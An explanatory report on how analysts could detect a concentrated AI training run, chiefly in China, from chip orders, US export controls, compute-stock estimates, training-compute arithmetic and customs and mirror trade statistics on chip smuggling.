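# Chip purchases and cluster building as evidence of a concentrated AI training effort

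## What is a concentrated training effort, and how could chip purchases reveal it?

A concentrated training effort is a decision to put an unusually large share of a country's AI chips into one training run or a few. A government might order it, or a company might choose it for commercial reasons. The country could then end up with a more capable model than outsiders expected. Analysts would like some warning but cannot observe the decision, so they watch the hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained that hardware is the natural thing to watch because people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain dominated by a few companies. Nearly all the public evidence concerns China, whose access to American-designed chips the United States has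 restricted since 2022.

### Chips, clusters and runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, and it performs far more simple calculations at the same time than an ordinary processor does. Most of the chips discussed here are designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, whose capabilities Nvidia reduced so that it could sell them in China under the American limits at the time. Its Blackwell generation is newer and faster. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Because these chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually count a mix of them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of one H100.

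High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory mounted beside a chip's processor, and it limits how fast data reaches the processor. With slower memory, the processor spends much of its time idle, waiting for data. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market. A country that wants to make its own AI chips therefore needs a supply of HBM, and its HBM purchases can be evidence of chips it has not yet made.

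A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model by processing an enormous body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The same chips can usually do both, which makes it hard to infer a buyer's intentions from its purchases.

The two jobs differ in how closely the chips must work together. In a large training run, developers divide the work among thousands of chips, giving each a slice of the data, a slice of the model, or both. The chips have to exchange results repeatedly, and if the exchange is slow they all sit idle. Developers therefore use a cluster, a set of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one computation. Sastry and colleagues count any computing power that works as a single system as a cluster, even if its parts are far apart, but they note that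 developers usually gather the chips in large data centres to reduce communication overhead. According to CSIS, a leading data centre might hold as many as 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024.

Inference is easier to spread across many sites than training, because each copy of a model needs a comparatively small group of chips and the copies need not communicate with one another. A company could serve its users well with 50,000 chips spread over fifty buildings, but a single training run across the same buildings would be much harder to engineer.

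### From purchase to run

To show that a concentrated training effort is under way, an analyst has to establish five things, using different records for each: that someone ordered the chips, that they arrived, that the buyer installed them, that a fast network connected them, and that the operator used them for a single training run.

| Link | What the analyst must show | Records that bear on it |
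|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A buyer has committed to a quantity of chips | Licence applications, contracts, suppliers' order forecasts |
| Delivered | The chips have reached the buyer | Customs records, suppliers' reported sales, smuggling prosecutions |
| Installed | The chips sit in racks with power and cooling | Satellite images, electricity connections, construction tenders |
| Networked | A fast network joins them | Purchases of switches and optical cable, operators' technical papers |
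| Used for one run | The operator gave most of them a single computation | The finished model, its developer's account of the training |

Public data are most plentiful at the top of the table. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a database of chip sales, built from financial reports and company disclosures, and another of chip imports, built from customs and domestic production data. Both are useful for estimating how much computing power a country has, but neither shows what the owners did with it.

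If a cluster of 50,000 chips exists, someone must have obtained 50,000 chips. The reverse doesn't follow, because chips on order may never ship, and delivered chips can sit in a warehouse, go to a dozen separate companies, or be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model.

The H200 in 2026 shows how many chips can be lost between a request to sell them and their delivery. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that American companies had sought permission to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. In mid-July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful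 H200 AI chips* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

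An analyst who treated the licence requests as a count of chips that companies already had would have been wrong by millions of chips. Even the 10,000 chips at one company might be spread across several buildings, and they might be used for inference rather than training.

The Hong Kong stock also shows that whether chips count as "delivered" depends on which border is meant. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the mainland has separate customs from Hong Kong, so a shipment can be an export to China under US rules without yet being an import in the mainland's records.

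Nvidia's reported revenue looks too low for a count of 600,000 chips. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip, but modern AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia booked much of the Hong Kong stock in another period, it had not yet booked it at all, or the count is too high. The count relies on two unnamed people, so it calls for some caution, but a supplier's revenue is also an imperfect guide to where its chips are.

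### Indicators and likelihood ratios

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if a suspected activity is under way than if it is not. This definition is easy to meet, and a jump in chip orders meets it. An analyst also needs to know how much more likely the event is, which the likelihood ratio measures. The ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not help the analyst choose between them.

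For example, suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a country is preparing a concentrated training run and a 90% chance that its companies are only expanding their ordinary business, so the odds are 1 to 9. Orders for chips then jump. The analyst thinks a jump is 90% likely if the country is preparing the run and 60% likely if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%.

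Suppose instead that the analyst had found most of the new chips on one fast network, and thought this 80% likely under the concentrated hypothesis and 10% likely under the ordinary one. The ratio is 8, the odds become 8 to 9, and the probability rises to about 47%. Multiplying by the 1.5 from the orders as well would be a mistake. Nobody can fill a cluster with new chips without first acquiring them, so an analyst who already knows about the cluster learns almost nothing more from the orders.

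Most of the argument about real purchases is over how often orders would jump without a concentrated training effort, which was 60% in this example. They would probably jump quite often. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a buyer whose purchases double in nine months has only kept pace with the market. Demand for inference also increases orders, as does stockpiling, which means buying chips before they are needed because supply may later be cut off. A rumour of new controls can trigger stockpiling.

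An analyst also needs an estimate of a country's total chip supply, because how concentrated an effort is depends on the share of that supply that goes into one run. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. A cluster that would be one of many in the United States could therefore take up a noticeable part of China's supply.

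### The American controls

Each change to the US controls altered what Chinese companies could lawfully buy, so the significance of a purchase may depend on its date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules. It usually requires exporters to get a licence rather than banning sales outright, and announces a "presumption of denial", which means that the government expects to refuse the licence.

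- 7 October 2022: BIS released the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and also the equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS widened the net with a rule that appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It caught the H800, and it applied the chip controls to companies with Chinese headquarters wherever in the world they bought.
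- 2 December 2024: BIS added HBM. The rule set a limit of 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack. CSIS notes that this blocked every version more advanced than HBM2, a type that dates from 2016, and that Huawei had until then bought HBM from foreign suppliers, most notably Samsung.
- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. This came as a notice to the company, without a published rule.
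- July 2025: the government reversed course and assured Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences. The licence requirement itself stayed in place.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the change in December 2025, with 25% of the proceeds to go to the United States, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts.
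- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule took effect that reaches Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets export conditions that also create evidence. An applicant must state how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers, and its total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. The applicant must also list remote users with ties to China and several other countries. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so to qualify, an H200 made in Taiwan must enter the United States before going to a Chinese buyer, which adds a border crossing to the customs records.

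The November rule addresses a gap in the purchase chain, since a Chinese company can train a model on chips that it never bought and that never entered China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. This equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading training run uses. The rule combines the capacity of separate sites if a network lets them operate as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centres that already serve such companies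 above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

As of December 2026, a buyer in China may receive H200s if BIS approves the sale. Faster chips, including Blackwell models such as the B200, remain under a presumption of denial. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne reported that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

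## How many chips does a very large training run need?

The number of chips a training run needs depends on how much arithmetic the run involves, how fast each chip works and how long the developer is willing to wait. Outsiders can estimate all three, at least roughly, and compare the resulting chip count with the number of chips a country has.

### The arithmetic

A language model consists of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

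training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. It leaves out some computation, such as relating each token to earlier ones in a long text. It also leaves out the further training that developers do after pre-training, the main phase in which the model learns from a large body of text.

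To get from operations to chips, divide by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips ≈ training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, gives enough detail about one model to test the arithmetic. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure about 18 times too high.

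DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so utilisation was about 35%. A result above 100% would have been impossible and a very low one suspicious, so the disclosed figures are at least consistent with one another. This doesn't prove that they are true, because the utilisation was calculated from them.

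Utilisation also depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit numbers. Measured against the H800's 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17%, half the figure for the 16-bit peak. An analyst who combines a utilisation figure from one precision with a peak speed from the other will be wrong by a factor of two.

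DeepSeek's whole training run, including an extension to longer texts and a brief final phase, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so a company that wants to make such a model needs more computing power than the final run uses.

### A run of 10²⁷ operations

A run of 10²⁷ operations is about 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Suppose the developer has H100s, allows 100 days and achieves 35% of the 16-bit peak. In that time one chip performs about 3×10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 330,000 chips. Changing the precision or the length of the run gives the following numbers, with utilisation held at 35%:

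| Length of run | H100s at 16-bit precision | H100s at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| 100 days | 330,000 | 170,000 |
| 200 days | 170,000 | 84,000 |

The 8-bit column is optimistic because it assumes that a developer can keep 35% utilisation after the peak has doubled, and DeepSeek reached about half of that. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with mostly 8-bit arithmetic, 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 340,000 H800s, nearly the same as the 16-bit figure. Utilisation may also fall in a cluster much larger than DeepSeek's. At 25% of the 16-bit peak, the 100-day run would need 470,000 chips.

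Training for longer is a more dependable way to reduce the number of chips needed, and developers have done this. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run that lasts most of a year keeps the cluster from being used for other work, and better methods may have been developed by the time it finishes.

The number of chips also depends on their type. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76. At those ratings, the 100-day run would need roughly 130,000 B300s or 440,000 Ascend 910Cs if both reached the same utilisation as the H100, which is a generous assumption for Huawei's chips.

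The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, and a projection from the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Epoch AI has named Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) gives a newer and higher figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, drawing on numbers from the *New York Times*. The worked example is therefore about the size of the largest run with a published estimate as of late 2026. Developers seldom disclose these numbers, so there may be larger runs that nobody outside has estimated.

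A very capable model may need much less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably less. This includes training after pre-training. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. Still, a company near the front of the field made some of its models with runs that would occupy about 33,000 H100s for 100 days. Analysts who look only for 10²⁷-operation runs could miss an effort to build such a model.

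### How many chips China has

Nobody publishes a reliable count of China's AI chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk made two estimates in 2026, one by counting chips and the other by counting the work that chips do.

Aqib Zakaria made the first, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by adding up every route through which Chinese companies get computing power. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (The companion article rounds it to 2.7 million.)

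| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies and most of the chips were models that Nvidia made specially for China. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the legal total. Each counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow, but Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference because of its memory. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up about three quarters of the domestic total.

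More than a third of the total is capacity rented outside China, the part Zakaria trusts least. To estimate it, Zakaria assigned ranges to known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered access. A simulation then drew random values from these ranges many times. Zakaria also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

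Without the rented capacity, the estimate falls to about 1.8 million H100e. This is the figure to compare with Epoch AI's, which covers chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

The two counts are close, but they aren't independent. Zakaria took the legal sales and the Huawei figures from Epoch AI's data, so an error in that data would affect both counts. They differ mainly on smuggled chips, where Epoch AI assumed that more were from the powerful Blackwell generation.

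ChinaTalk's second estimate looks at first like better confirmation. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated the work that Chinese AI systems do and asked how many chips it would require. Corvino and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished, and Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has four steps:

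1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference would keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training needs another 128,000. Corvino started from DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, raised them by half on the suspicion that Chinese labs understate their computing, and scaled up to the runs and experiments of some twenty organisations.
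4. The sum is about 558,000. Corvino divided it by 20%, the assumed share of all Chinese AI chips that are operating at a given moment, to reach 2.8 million.

The last step divides the result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. The 20% is based on conversations and commonly proposed values. Using 30% instead gives a total of 1.9 million, and using 10% gives 5.6 million. The step also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. By Corvino's figures, 237,000 chips would be running inference at a typical moment, and about 34,000 would be training, averaged over the year. Dividing the sum of those by 20% gives only 1.4 million. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

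Rented capacity is less visible in the second estimate. Corvino counted work regardless of where the chips were, so a Chinese model that runs in a Malaysian data centre adds to the demand. An analyst therefore can't use the result to determine how much of the computing power is in China.

Chinese official figures offer a rough check on independent estimates of the number of chips inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision by June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a later government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if the precision is the same. That is close to the independent estimates, but the two official figures may not count the same things. Together they imply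 that capacity doubled in six months, which is faster than the market forecast Tao cites of 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year.

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18%, which is larger than its 10% share of the computing power. The shares differ because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips, so counting chips alone would make China's capacity look almost twice as large relative to the rest of the world.

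### What 2026 added

All these totals describe the end of 2025 or soon after, and the stock has grown since. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has also estimated chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, the central estimate is about 800,000 H100e. Grunewald expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of it and Huawei's Ascends about 25%. Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries, would supply the rest. The forecast excludes rented capacity because the Chinese user doesn't own the chips.

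H200s make up 60% of the forecast total, and their deliveries have so far fallen short. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that share is about 480,000 H200s. The stock reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would more than cover this, but if it stays there and the other routes deliver what Grunewald expected, China will acquire about 320,000 H100e for the year.

Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap. Grunewald thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit how many finished chips it could assemble, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling may have brought in more chips than the forecast allowed for. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended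 up in China. Epoch AI puts one American data centre at about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 950,000 H100e, though the ratio depends on the type of chip.

### A ceiling on the largest run

The stock of chips limits how large a run can be. If 2 million H100e in China all worked on a single computation for 100 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform about 6×10²⁷ operations, six times the worked example. A claim that China was secretly doing a 10²⁸-operation run in 100 days would therefore be hard to believe, unless the stock estimates were badly wrong or much of the computing took place abroad.

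The practical limit is much lower. The 2 million includes H20s, each of which does so little arithmetic that a developer would have to connect many of them. It also combines Nvidia and Huawei chips, which use different software. Many companies own these chips, and most are presumably busy with other work. Suppose the government could gather only the Ascend 910Cs. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100e. With the same generous assumption about utilisation, those chips could perform about 2×10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

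The limit for a single site is even lower. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 81,000 H100e in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It could perform about 2.4×10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and would need more than a year to perform 10²⁷. By the same calculation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the capacity, could perform 10²⁷ operations in a month.

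A 10²⁷-operation run would also break with how Chinese developers appear to use their chips. It would take about 800 million H100-hours, while Corvino estimates that all Chinese laboratories together use about 300 million a year for AI training, including experiments.

### Runs too small to see

National totals can therefore help to rule out an extremely large run, but they are nearly useless for detecting runs of the size that Chinese laboratories have recently made. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, about 0.1% of a stock of 2 million. Chinese models of 2026 have used more computing power, but even a run with ten times the operations of DeepSeek-V3 would need only about 11,000 H100s for 100 days, or roughly 0.5% of the stock.

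The errors in the totals are far larger than that. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a gap about 640 times the size of DeepSeek's cluster. The normal flow of new chips would also hide such a run. At the rate Grunewald forecast, China would acquire about 2,200 H100e a day, the equivalent of the DeepSeek-V3 cluster.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed, would use about 33,000 H100s for 100 days. That is less than 2% of the stock and about two weeks of acquisitions at the forecast rate, too few for an analyst to detect in national figures.

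A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a sixth of the stock, or five months of acquisitions at the forecast rate. If a developer bought all those chips new and in addition to normal demand, the purchases should be visible. But in a country that already has 2 million H100e, the organisers could instead take chips from inference or from other laboratories, and the run would then not show up in the year's purchases.

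## What do customs records show about AI chips?

Importers normally have to declare the type, quantity and value of the chips they bring into a country, and governments publish the totals. Customs records are therefore one of the few sources on chip deliveries that do not depend on what Nvidia or its customers choose to disclose. Their main weakness is that no customs category contains only AI chips.

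### The codes

Customs services classify goods by HS code, the international number for a type of product. The first four digits give a broad heading and the first six a narrower subheading. Countries that use the system share these six digits, and many add their own after them. AI hardware can fall under three codes, depending on how finished it is.

| HS code | What it covers | AI hardware | Ordinary goods under the same code |
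|---|---|---|---|
| 8471 | Computers and their units | Complete AI servers | Laptops, office servers, keyboards, disk drives |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator cards and boards that carry AI chips | Motherboards, cases, cooling fans |
| 8542 | Integrated circuits | Unmounted AI processors, high-bandwidth memory | Phone processors, controllers for washing machines, ordinary memory |

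A single H100 can fall under all three customs categories in turn, because it leaves the packaging plant as an integrated circuit, becomes part of a board, and ends up inside a server.

The trade in ordinary chips and computers is very large. World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site, puts world exports in 2024 at $967.6 billion for integrated circuits and $586 billion for computers and their parts. The 330,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $8 billion at $25,000 each, less than 1% of the value of integrated circuit exports.

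Narrower codes help a little in isolating AI hardware. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses subheading 8542.31, for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips, and 8471.80, for miscellaneous computer units, as a proxy for servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under 8542.31 and $35 billion under 8471.80. But 8542.31 also includes processors with no connection to AI, such as those in phone repair kits, and 8471.80 leaves out servers that exporters declare under 8471.50, a subheading for processing units. Analysts who choose different subheadings can therefore get very different totals for the same trade.

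### Unit values

A unit value is the declared value of a shipment, or of a month's trade, divided by the number of items. Unit values can help identify AI hardware because it is so expensive. James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, notes that the average chip China exports is worth about a dollar, while Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Integrated circuits declared at $30,000 each are therefore very unlikely to be meant for household appliances.

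Published totals are harder to read because they average expensive and cheap goods together. If an analyst knows roughly what each kind costs, the average gives an estimate of the mix:

AI servers ≈ all servers × (average value − ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)

Suppose a country imports 1,000 servers in a month at an average price of $20,000. If an ordinary server costs $5,000 and an AI server costs $300,000, about 51 of them are AI servers. If an ordinary server costs $10,000, the estimate falls to 34. The average would also be $20,000 if buyers imported only good office servers at that price and no AI servers.

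The price of an AI server is also hard to determine. The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) reports that a server with eight B300s can sell for $3 million in China, more than double its American price. An analyst who divided a Chinese import value by the American price could count two servers where there was one. A rising unit value doesn't always mean better chips either, because general price increases can also raise it. For example, higher memory prices inflated the value of China's chip exports, which nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier.

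In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to identify the ten-digit US customs codes for goods that go into AI data centres. Imports under these codes grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by only 3%. By 2025, the AI-related goods made up 23% of all US imports. The difference in growth is strong evidence of an AI building boom, but the codes cover everything used to build and run the infrastructure, so the figures can't show how many chips were imported.

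### Comparing two countries' records

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, which should in principle be about equal. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, makes this comparison for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

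The direction of the gap fits smuggling. A smuggler has to deceive the authorities who enforce export controls, and those are on the Malaysian side. The importer has less reason to lie on arrival because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out in its smuggling estimate. The importer can therefore declare the servers as servers, so the Chinese record will be the more accurate of the two.

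An analyst can estimate how many chips the $3.2 billion gap represents by dividing it by a price per chip. In Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, several consignments of H100s work out at about $25,000 a chip. At that price, the gap would represent about 130,000 H100s. The largest case on the list was about half B200s and works out at about $31,000 a chip. At that price, the gap would represent about 100,000 chips, equal to about 180,000 H100e because the B200 is faster. Both results are well below Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by all routes. If the Chinese importers declared grey-market prices, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, the number of chips could be as low as half these estimates.

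Even the higher figure, accumulated over two years, is about half of what the 10²⁷-operation run would need, but it is nearly 90 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

Two countries' records can differ for several innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but this typically adds only a few percent, and the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this has little effect on a two-year total. Malaysian exporters might also, in good faith, classify goods as computer parts when Chinese importers classify the same goods as servers. An analyst can test for this by comparing the two countries' combined totals for codes 8471 and 8473.30.

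A more serious possibility is that the goods travelled through a third place. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are headed. If a factory in Malaysia sold servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resold them to the mainland, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong and China would record an import from Malaysia. That could produce a large gap even if everyone filled in the forms correctly. If this were the main cause, Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and other trading hubs should be large enough to account for the missing $3.2 billion.

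Even a genuine gap would not prove that the servers held banned chips. Some could be ordinary servers, and until April 2025 others could lawfully have held H20s. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between when they were introduced in 2024 and when the United States restricted them. Unit values would separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but they would be less useful for telling an H20 server from one with a few banned chips.

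Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported that from 14 July 2025 Malaysia required exporters to have a permit for high-performance American AI chips and to notify the government at least 30 days before shipping them. The totals for 2024–25 combine about eighteen months before the rule with less than six months after it, so detecting any effect would require the monthly figures. A narrower gap after July could mean that smuggling had fallen, that smugglers had moved to another country, or that lawful exporters had begun to describe their goods more carefully.

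Mirror statistics also miss anything that neither country records. If a smuggler misdescribes the servers to customs in both countries, the two records agree and the analyst sees no gap.

### Following chips out of Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor and its memory into one component, so Taiwan is a natural place to count them. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, uses this fact and customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. The 72% American and roughly 10% Chinese shares given earlier come from this explorer. The American lead has been growing, and 何 reports that the United States took 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026.

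Starting with Taiwan's exports reduces the problem of mixed codes, since an analyst can compare them with what is known about production there. The final destination is harder to work out because many chips go first to a country that builds them into servers. Waugh found that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and exports of AI-related goods, which is consistent with components going there for assembly and returning in finished machines. Counting every chip toward the first country it reached would overstate Mexico's AI industry and understate that of the United States.

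The same problem can hide chips that reach China. If a server is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then smuggled into China, it belongs in the Chinese total, but the Taiwanese record will list Malaysia as the destination. Any estimate of China's share must therefore include an allowance for smuggling, and any error in that allowance carries over into the share. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is wide, so the American figure probably has a much smaller percentage error than the Chinese one.

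### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia rose sharply in early 2025. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs, the family of processors that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce puts April's imports at $2.74 billion, more than double the $1.12 billion that Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports for January.

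Both articles took these numbers from a post on X that cited Taiwanese government data. "GPU" isn't an HS category, so someone had to choose which codes to count as GPUs, and the choice affects the result. For exports of computer systems in March alone, TrendForce gives $2.4 billion and an earlier article from Tom's Hardware gives $1.87 billion. That difference is too small to explain the surge, but the dollar figures can't reliably be converted into an exact number of chips.

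Some observers thought the hardware was for Malaysian data centres, while others suspected much of it was on its way to China. Good evidence supports the first view. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports 117 approved projects. Buyers also had an innocent reason to hurry, because the American AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

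Some of the hardware may have gone to factories. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that the American company Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. But Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's March exports of computer parts to Malaysia at only $60.8 million, about 3% of its figure for complete systems. Parts should have made up more of the trade if the main purpose had been to build servers from components. Factories that only fit finished servers into racks could still account for some of the trade.

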